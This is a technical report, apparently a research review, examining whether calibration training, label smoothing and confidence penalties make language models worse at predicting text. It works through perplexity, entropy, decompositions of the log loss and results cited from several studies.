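# Does calibration training make language models worse at predicting text?

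## Calibration, text likelihood and perplexity

Calibration training changes a language model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right, how often words occur in text, or a spread of outcomes that a user has requested. The model uses the same probabilities to predict text. The worry behind this report is that training a model to be less confident, or to spread its choices more widely, might also shift probability from likely words to unlikely ones in text unrelated to the training. Ordinary writing would then become less probable under the model, and its perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, would rise.

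In the main test across several model families, calibration training mostly did not make models worse at predicting text. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained twelve models to produce random numbers on request and measured perplexity on unrelated text before and after. Perplexity held steady or fell in nearly all of them, and rose by one to two percent in the smallest Llama model. This result may not apply to other kinds of calibration training, because "calibration" covers several quite different things and researchers have tested the other kinds less directly.

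### Scoring a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A program generates text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. It scores existing text by looking up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

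Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here it is with invented probabilities, powers of two to keep the arithmetic clean, and with the opening "I" taken as given:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| I really | like | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/128 | 7 bits |

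The last column holds the surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, which grows as the probability shrinks. The three tokens cost 15 bits in all, or 5 bits each on average. That average is the log loss, and it also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity. Most papers use natural logarithms, which turn 5 bits into about 3.47. For a text of $T$ scored tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L},$$

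where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $x_t$. The perplexity of the chocolate sentence is 32: on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers. If calibration training halved the probability of each of these tokens, each would cost one more bit and the perplexity would double to 64. This is the damage that the worry predicts, in miniature.

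Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total surprisal of a text is the smallest number of bits that can encode it for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor can compress text into a smaller file. Practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of this minimum on long sequences.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into two tokens but gives the whole word the same probability as before. The sentence still takes 15 bits, now spread over four tokens, so the average falls to 3.75 bits per token and the perplexity to about 13.5. The second model looks more than twice as good, even though it predicts the text exactly as well as the first. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total bits by the length of the text in bytes. The scored part of the sentence is 22 bytes long,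 including spaces, so both models score 15/22, or about 0.68 bits per byte. Baldelli and colleagues report both measures on PALOMA, a benchmark of text from many domains. They use it as held-out text, which is set aside for testing and plays no part in the training under study.

Entropy is easy to confuse with log loss, and the difference matters a good deal for this question. Entropy describes how spread out a next-token distribution is, whatever token comes next:

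$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A distribution with all its weight on one token has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. A model that puts 99% on "pizza" after "I really like" has very low entropy there and a very high loss if the next word is "chocolate". Flattening, in the sense used from here on, means moving probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones across contexts in general. It raises entropy. Whether it raises log loss as well depends on whether the model had good grounds for its confidence to begin with.

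### Three meanings of calibration

The oldest of the three in machine learning concerns answers. A model gives an answer and a confidence, and it has good answer calibration if the confidence agrees with how often such answers are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the perfect case as

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

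where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Take a quiz answer given at 80%. Nobody can say from that one answer whether the 80% was right. But out of a hundred answers given at 80%, about eighty should be correct.

To measure how far a real model falls short, Guo and colleagues sort its answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps:

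$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

This is the expected calibration error, where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.05.

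A low error does not make a model useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, and reporting 50% every time, scores perfectly. (They also square the gaps, so their figures do not line up with those from Guo's formula.)

Token calibration concerns how often tokens occur in text, where there may be no right answer. A model has perfect token calibration if, among all the positions in a body of text where it gave some token a probability of $p$, that token came next in a fraction $p$ of them. For example, if the model gives "York" a probability of 40% in many passages ending in "New", then "York" should follow in four out of ten of them, and "Zealand", "Year" and other tokens should follow in the rest at their own rates.

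Distributional calibration uses another standard, a target distribution set by the prompt. A model asked for a random weekday should give each of the seven days a probability of 1/7, or each day from Monday to Friday a probability of 1/5 if it takes "weekday" to exclude weekends. Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" in this sense, defining it as agreement between output probabilities and a target statistical distribution. They distinguish it from calibration about the model's own uncertainty.

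The usual measure of distance from such a target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a target $q$ and a model distribution $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits per draw needed to encode draws from $q$ using the probabilities in $p$ instead of those in $q$. If a model puts 64% on Wednesday and 6% on each other day, and the target gives all seven days equal probability, the divergence is about 0.76 bits. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

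All three standards can apply to the same word. A model that knows which day of the week January 1, 2000 was should put nearly all its probability on "Saturday" when asked. It should put a seventh on "Saturday" when asked for a random day. When it predicts the next word in a stranger's email after "the party is on", its probability for "Saturday" should match how often people write that word in such emails, which is probably well over a seventh of the time. A model can meet any one of these standards and miss the others. For example, if people who try to name a random day favor Wednesday, a model with perfect token calibration on their writing will favor it too, and so will fail to pick days uniformly at random.

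Baldelli and colleagues found that, before any calibration training, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model put 90% of its probability on an average of 2.3 first tokens when asked for a random name, city, animal or similar item. Neither good text prediction nor well-calibrated confidence would have prevented this concentration.

Even within answer calibration, two ways of measuring the same model's confidence can give different results. Tian and colleagues compared two methods on chat models from 2023. In the first, they sampled ten answers to each question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. In the second, they asked the model to state a probability along with its answer. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 with the first method and 0.024 with the second. A stated probability is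 itself a string of tokens, so training can improve its calibration without calibrating the probabilities of the answers.

For the question of text likelihood this separation does most of the work. Only token calibration concerns the same quantity that perplexity measures, namely the probability of the tokens in ordinary text, and improving it should as a rule lower the log loss. Training for calibrated quiz answers or random weekdays has a target somewhere else, and reaches ordinary text only because the model uses the same weights for everything. (The "calibration data" that engineers use when they compress a model is a different thing altogether: sample text that they run through the network to decide which weights to round or remove, and how.)

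### Pretraining, post-training and adapters

Developers build a model in stages, and the meaning of a perplexity measurement depends on the stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. In this report, a "pretrained model" has had no other training.

Post-training follows pretraining and includes instruction tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed at a task or that a judge rates highly. Raschka describes post-training as giving the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining. Tian and colleagues note that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the most preferred answers, whereas pretraining rewards matching the relative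 frequency of the possible ones. In their tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning from human feedback generally worsened the calibration of the model's answer probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues argue that neither stage gives a model any incentive to sample faithfully from a distribution that a user requests.

The twelve models in the study by Baldelli and colleagues had already been through post-training before calibration training began. The study's tables label these starting points "Base", which usually means a pretrained model, so this report uses "original checkpoint" instead. Post-training may have already lowered the original checkpoints' text likelihood, so a before-and-after comparison could show a gain as well as a loss.

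The calibration training itself touched only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the weights of a model and adds a trainable correction to some of its weight matrices. A frozen matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 16, the setting that Baldelli and colleagues used, the correction to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, beside 16.8 million frozen ones. They attached adapters to the attention layers, the parts of the network through which each position draws on earlier text.

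Removing the adapter restores the original checkpoint exactly, so the model can be compared cleanly with and without it. The adapter is small but may still do harm, because every text passes through it while it is attached, whether a novel, a legal brief or a request for a random number, and nothing in the setup limits its effect to the prompts it was trained on.

### Why developers watch text likelihood

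In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that arises in one simple process, training a compressor (or, equivalently, a predictor) on a very large body of data. If so, developers should track progress in compression. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own perplexity record.

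That record covers 13 pretrained models since GPT-3.5, scored on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

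Earlier evidence supports the link between prediction and ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that, across a range of language models, those that compressed text better had higher average benchmark scores. It fitted a straight line to the scores plotted against bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte.

Perplexity is less closely linked to capability after post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers pretraining only, "missing at least half the picture", and observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them must have come from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect in reasoning models with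 public weights. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

Mowshowitz also complains that differences in tokenizers and training data make scores hard to compare between model families. A before-and-after test on a single model avoids this problem, since the tokenizer and the text stay the same and only the adapter changes. His complaint about coverage still applies, because under one variant of the calibration training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's perplexity improved while its combined score on short benchmarks fell from 0.619 to 0.584.

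## Why better calibration should lower log loss, and when it need not

Suppose that a certain token comes next in 70% of some group of contexts, and that a model gives it a probability of 90% in all of them. Treat the other tokens as a single alternative with the remaining 10%. In seven cases out of ten the model's loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). In the other three it is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.303 nats. The average is 0.765 nats, a perplexity of 2.15. The same sum for two other probabilities gives:

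| Probability given to the token | Log loss (nats) | Perplexity | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.765 | 2.15 | 0.154 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0.082 |

The loss is lowest at the true frequency. Calibrating this model makes it less confident, which raises the entropy of its prediction from 0.325 to 0.611 nats, but also makes the text more likely under the model. Any prediction between about 43% and 90% has a lower loss than 90%, including 50%, which is too flat. A drop in log loss after a correction therefore shows that the new probabilities fit the text better than the old ones, but they may now be too flat.

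The errors at 90% and 50% are both 20 percentage points, but the overconfident one adds nearly twice as much to the log loss because it leaves only 10% probability for the three cases in ten where something else comes next.

### Splitting the log loss

The same reasoning works for a whole vocabulary and a whole body of text. Take all the positions where the model gave one particular next-token distribution $S$, and let $C$ be the distribution of the tokens that actually came next at those positions. With $Y$ for the token that came next, the average loss splits in two:

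$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln S(Y)]}_{\text{log loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,S)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

In the example, $S$ is 90/10 and $C$ is 70/30, so the calibration error is 0.154 nats and the refinement error is 0.611 nats. Refinement error depends on how well the predictions separate cases, and is low if positions that share a prediction nearly always continue in the same way.

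*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that a version of this split holds for every strictly proper score, including log loss. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster does best on average only by stating the true probabilities.

Replacing each $S$ with its $C$ removes the calibration error. It leaves the refinement error unchanged, as long as the correction doesn't merge cases that the model kept separate. So correcting calibration in this way on a body of text lowers the log loss on that text by exactly the calibration error removed.

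Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence with a single number, satisfies the proviso about separation, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Methods that change the training itself may not. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) found that many of them improved calibration but worsened refinement, because they lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which made the two harder to tell apart by confidence. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the same problem and adds a training term for refinement to counter it.

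The two errors can also change separately during ordinary training. Berta and colleagues found that they reached their lowest points at different times in an image classifier. The version of the network with the lowest total loss did not have the lowest value of either error.

### Calibrated and still bad at predicting text

A model that ignores the text so far and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency has perfect token calibration. If "the" makes up 5% of all words, the model gives it a 5% chance at every position, and "the" does come next in 5% of positions. The same holds for every other word. But the model predicts text very badly because it ignores context. For example, it gives "the" a 5% chance of following "the", which rarely happens.

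Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, work through a two-case version of this, which carries over to words. Say that half the appearances of "New" are in articles about American banks, where "York" follows 90% of the time, and half are in articles about rugby, where it follows 10% of the time. Compare three models:

| Probability of "York" (banks / rugby) | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss (nats) | Perplexity |
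|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.021 | 0.325 | 0.346 | 1.41 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.38 |

The model that gives "York" a 50% probability every time is perfectly calibrated, since "York" follows half the time overall, but its predictions don't use the topic. Training that turned the overconfident model in the second row into this one would improve calibration but make the model worse at predicting the text, raising its perplexity by 42%.

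Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the refinement error once more. With $X$ for the preceding text,

$$\mathbb{E}[H(C)] = I(Y;X \mid S) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains even when the preceding text is used perfectly, here 0.325 nats. The mutual information $I(Y;X \mid S)$ is the information about the next token that the text contains but the prediction lacks, which is 0.368 nats for the model that always gives 50%. Adjusting that model's output cannot recover this information, because the output is the same in both kinds of article.

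The split is hard to apply usefully to a large language model, because such a model hardly ever produces exactly the same distribution over 100,000 tokens twice. If every context has its own distribution, then $C$ is the true next-token distribution for that context, all the avoidable loss counts as calibration error, and a model is perfectly calibrated in this strict sense only if it predicts perfectly. Token calibration as usually measured is weaker, because it pools all the positions where one token received the same probability, whatever the other tokens received. A model can be well calibrated by this measure and still have plenty of avoidable loss. A more useful measure in practice is how much of the loss a *simple* correction could remove.

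### Corrections that would lower the loss

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) answers this for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the next token is "York". It considers post-processing, in which a function replaces the model's probability with another one without looking at the text again. For example, the function might change every 90% to 70%.

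A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its log loss. If it is calibrated, the true frequency among the cases where it gives probability $v$ is $v$. Log loss is lowest at the true frequency, so changing $v$ raises the loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing each $v$ with the true frequency in those cases lowers the loss.

Real networks are only roughly calibrated, and arbitrary post-processing could be absurdly intricate. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments. They convert the probability to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, and let the post-processing shift this number by at most 4, with a shift that changes no faster than the log-odds do. Call the largest fall in loss that such an adjustment can achieve the gap. They measure miscalibration with a quantity $c$, the strongest correlation between the prediction errors and any suitably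 smooth function of the log-odds, and prove that

$$2c^2 \le \text{gap} \le 4c.$$

For the model that gives 90% where the truth is 70%, $c$ is 0.2, so the gap must lie between 0.08 and 0.8 nats, and it is 0.154. The model that gives 50% also has a $c$ of 0.2, and its gap of 0.082 is close to the lower limit. The result means that a simple adjustment can always improve a badly calibrated predictor, but can gain little once the predictor is nearly calibrated.

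Minimizing log loss does not always produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show a case where logistic regression, which fits a fixed S-shaped curve, is badly calibrated. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Where the classes overlap, the true probability is flat at 50%, but the fitted curve rises through that region. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the regression moves away from 50% because doing so lowers the loss.

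Deep networks can avoid this problem, since a few extra layers can represent a smooth adjustment, and training should find it if it lowers the loss. However, the relevant loss is the loss on new data, and older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were often overconfident on new images. Large language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation and have not proved it for real networks.

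If they are right, a pretrained model should gain little from simple recalibration on text like its training data. A model later trained with reinforcement learning may gain more.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibration of the next token differs from calibration of the answer. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the probability of the first token is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the city. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the post-processing idea to the meaning of answers.

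They measure confidence by sampling, as Tian and colleagues did. They sample 50 answers to each question and group the answers that have the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model has semantic calibration if, for example, the largest group is correct on 70% of the questions with 70% confidence. This is a form of answer calibration that requires no special output from the model.

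Suppose the largest group is correct only 60% of the time at 70% confidence. Then we can lower the log loss on correct answers by scaling down the probability of every wording in that group, and scaling up everything else, whenever confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss.

The saving is small, though. Moving from 70% to 60% here saves about 0.023 nats per complete answer, which lowers perplexity by roughly 0.2% on a ten-token answer. Answer calibration can therefore improve visibly while perplexity hardly changes, even when measured only on the answers.

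The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that the model learns every easy improvement during pretraining. The adjustment above is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before writing its first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They prove that if it can, a small added circuit could make the adjustment token by token. This shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

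The results of more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions mostly fit the theory. Nearly all the pretrained models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family descended from the same Mistral model, the version with only supervised instruction tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while further preference training made calibration much worse. This difference is expected under the theory, because supervised tuning still minimizes log loss and preference training does not.

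Written reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics questions, even in pretrained models. A model that works through a problem step by step usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small adapters to predict the spread of a model's own final answers from the question alone. Models whose adapters did this well tended to be better calibrated.

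### Matching entropy to log loss

Another kind of calibration compares the text that a model writes with the text that people write. A model has entropy calibration if the average surprisal of its own generations equals its log loss on human text:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{entropy of generations}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{log loss on human text}},$$

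where $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ the source of human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the comparison and found a large mismatch. The GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, while the corresponding figure for its own long generations was 61.2.

During training, a language model predicts each token from human text, but during generation it predicts from its own output. One odd token then makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd token more likely.

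A model can pass this test and still predict poorly. Braverman and colleagues point out that a model of overall word frequencies avoids the drift in entropy but has much higher perplexity. A model that gives all tokens equal probability passes exactly, because with $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, both its entropy and its log loss are $\ln V$ per token. In the opening example, a prediction of 50% also passes, with entropy and log loss both at 0.693 nats, even though the token comes next 70% of the time. This can happen because entropy calibration only requires average entropy to match average log loss, and large errors can cancel in those averages.

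Larger models do not solve the mismatch quickly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured it in pretrained models from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy started near the log loss and climbed above it as the text went on. The mismatch followed an approximate power law in model size, with these exponents:

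| Model families | Exponent, Wikipedia and stories | Change in mismatch with ten times the parameters | Exponent, code | Change in mismatch with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | about 0 | almost none | about −0.2 | 37% less |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | 26% less | about −0.35 | 55% less |

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between prose and code to rare words. In their simplified model, generation goes wrong whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. Prose has so many rare words that additional training data keeps introducing new ones, so the risk falls very slowly. Code has fewer rare words. The simplified model gives exponents of 0.09 for Wikipedia, −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for code. These are fairly close to the measured values, but three datasets are weak evidence for a law.

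The usual remedies raise log loss. Lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, brought entropy down toward the log loss but also raised the log loss. Instruction tuning generally did the same, and left the largest models with too little entropy. The Llama 3 models were an exception, which Cao and colleagues suspect was due to a tokenizer problem. So this kind of calibration can improve while text prediction gets worse. This is consistent with the split of the log loss, because the mismatch builds up in text that the model wrote, while the remedies also change its predictions on human text, which were already about right.

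The trade-off is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues proved this by adjusting the probability of entire texts instead of single tokens:

$$\hat p_\alpha(y) = \frac{\hat p(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha}.$$

If we choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text, the loss cannot exceed the original, because $\alpha = 0$, which leaves the model unchanged, is one of the options. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, which is equivalent to the model's entropy equaling its log loss. This adjustment is impractical because it requires computing $Z_\alpha$, a sum over every possible text of the given length, which no computer could carry out.

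Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a forecast of future entropy. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it, so tokens likely to lead to high entropy become less probable. They prove that this brings entropy close to log loss without raising log loss, and that it runs in polynomial time. The proof assumes that some learning method can predict future entropy accurately on new text.

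The procedure remains impractical because it requires a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token, or around 100 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000. Looking only one step ahead takes less computation. Braverman and colleagues used this approach to correct the entropy of an older type of network, which cut the perplexity of its generated text by about 20 points.

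### From one kind of prompt to other text

All these results compare losses on a single source of text. The calibration training at issue here uses one source, such as requests for random numbers, and the worry is that it will raise the loss on another, such as novels and web pages, because the model uses the same weights for both.

Calculus gives a rough picture of what may happen. Let $L_{\text{cal}}$ be the loss on the calibration prompts and $L_{\text{text}}$ the log loss on ordinary text. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{cal}}$ fastest, and changes the other loss by about

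$$\Delta L_{\text{text}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{cal}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{text}}.$$

The step lowers both losses if their gradients point in similar directions, but makes ordinary text less likely if they point in opposing directions. At a minimum of $L_{\text{text}}$, the gradient of that loss is zero, so the step has no first-order effect on it, and any small remaining effect can only raise it. If post-training has moved the model away from that minimum, the step can still lower $L_{\text{text}}$.

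Nakkiran and colleagues face a version of this problem. Strictly, their argument covers only the data a model was trained on, and they assume that pretraining is broad enough to include their test questions. They also sketch how a model could be calibrated on several datasets at once if it can easily tell them apart. A language model can surely tell a request for a random weekday from a page of a novel, so in principle it could learn to spread its choices across the days without changing its predictions for the novel. But a loss computed only on the requests does not reward it for keeping those predictions unchanged, and only a measurement on other text can show whether they changed.

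## Training objectives that smooth every token

Some training methods deliberately flatten the next-token distribution by changing the target, or penalizing confidence, at every token of the training text. The resulting increase in log loss is easier to work out because the training text and the text of interest can be the same.

### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target puts all its weight on the token $y$ that came next. Label smoothing takes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that weight and spreads it evenly over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

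$$\text{target}(v) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[v=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000, the token that came next has a target of just over 90%. Every other token has a target of one in a million, however absurd it would be in that place. The training loss is the log loss against this target:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln p(y) - \frac{\varepsilon}{V}\sum_v \ln p(v).$$

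Suppose that in some context the next token really follows a distribution $q$. Averaged over many such contexts, the target is $q$ mixed with the uniform distribution. Log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly outputs

$$p(v) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(v) + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}.$$

The last term is positive, so $p(v)$ is always more than $(1-\varepsilon)\,q(v)$, and therefore

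$$-\ln p(v) < -\ln q(v) - \ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

Smoothing therefore adds less than $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ to the loss on any token, compared with perfect prediction. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 0.105 nats, or about 11% in perplexity, regardless of vocabulary size. The actual increase is often close to the limit, because smoothing raises the probability only of tokens with a true probability below $1/V$, and most tokens in real text are far above that threshold. For example, a token with a true probability of 70% drops to 63%.

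The limit applies to a model with a perfect fit, tested on text like its training text. Real networks have other errors, which smoothing may reduce or increase.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and used label smoothing to train it. The paper reported that smoothing "hurts perplexity, as the model learns to be more unsure" but improves translation. Its English-to-German tests gave these results, where a higher BLEU score means more overlap with human translations.

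| Smoothing weight | Perplexity | Rise over no smoothing | Limit for a perfect fit | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | | | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 5% | 11% | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 17% | 25% | 25.7 |

The increases are well within the limits, although the comparison is loose because the unsmoothed network was not a perfect predictor either.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that, in the same setting, label smoothing improved the calibration of next-token predictions but made the network worse at predicting text. Smoothing cut calibration error from 0.056 to 0.019. But the smoothed network had a higher log loss than the unsmoothed one at every sampling temperature tested, meaning that it assigned lower probability to the correct tokens on average.

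Part of the explanation may be that smoothing discards information. It trains a network to treat all wrong options as equally wrong, whereas an unsmoothed network can learn that some are nearly right. Müller and colleagues saw this effect when they trained small networks to imitate larger ones at recognizing handwritten digits. A large network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but the small network that imitated it made more errors than the one that imitated the unsmoothed network (0.91% against 0.74%). In the split of the log loss, this would be a loss of refinement. But the calibration error here covers only the most probable token at each position, so bad probabilities for the other tokens could also account for some of the extra loss.

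### Confidence penalties

A confidence penalty rewards entropy directly. The loss at each position becomes

$$-\ln p(y) - \beta H(p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, show that it is closely related to label smoothing. Both add a KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution, but in opposite directions.

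The log loss added by the penalty has no limit like the one for label smoothing. As $\beta$ grows, the best-fitting prediction approaches the uniform distribution and the log loss approaches $\ln V$. At moderate $\beta$, the increase can be small. In the two-way choice from earlier, a token comes next 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, a model that minimizes the penalized loss gives that token a probability of 60%, and its log loss is 0.021 nats above the minimum.

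In practice, Pereyra and colleagues found that the penalty *lowered* perplexity. They trained a 66-million-parameter network of an older, recurrent type on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, and tuned each method on validation text:

| Training method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| No output penalty | 78.4 |
| Random errors in the labels | 77.7 |
| Label smoothing toward the uniform distribution | 76.6 |
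| Label smoothing toward overall word frequencies | 76.3 |
| Confidence penalty | 74.7 |

The best result is 4.7% below the baseline. Label smoothing also helped here, though it had hurt perplexity in the translation tests.

Later work on large language models found problems with a plain entropy reward. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned with this reward sometimes produced nonsense tokens. For very unlikely tokens, the entropy term can have a stronger effect than the log loss, so training raises probabilities throughout the tail of the distribution. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a plain entropy term raised entropy on all tokens alike, and that the extra entropy did not help a model solve more problems within 32 attempts.

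Newer methods are more selective. The same paper proposes one that raises entropy where it is already high and leaves confident predictions alone. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) applies an entropy term only to some tokens, selected by how many reasonable options there are. After later reinforcement learning, its Llama and Qwen models scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on mathematics benchmarks than models fine-tuned with ordinary log loss. If this selection works as intended, it should also reduce text likelihood less than smoothing every token would, since a continuation that is the only sensible one keeps its high probability.

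### When smoothing lowers perplexity

The opposite results in translation and on the Penn Treebank make sense if the second network was overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Suppose a phrase always continued with the same word in training. In new text it does so 95% of the time, and the other 5% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. An overfitted model gives the usual word 99.99%, and a well-fitted one gives it 95%. Mixing each prediction with 10% of the uniform distribution has these effects:

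| Model | Log loss before (nats) | Log loss after (nats) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 1.036 | 0.791 | −22% |
| Well fitted | 0.774 | 0.821 | +5% |

Smoothing adds about 0.1 nats to each model's loss whenever the usual word appears. In the rare cases when another word appears, smoothing helps the overfitted model much more, because that model had given each of the other tokens a probability of about one in a billion. Even with smoothing, though, the overfitted model predicts slightly worse than the well-fitted model did without smoothing.

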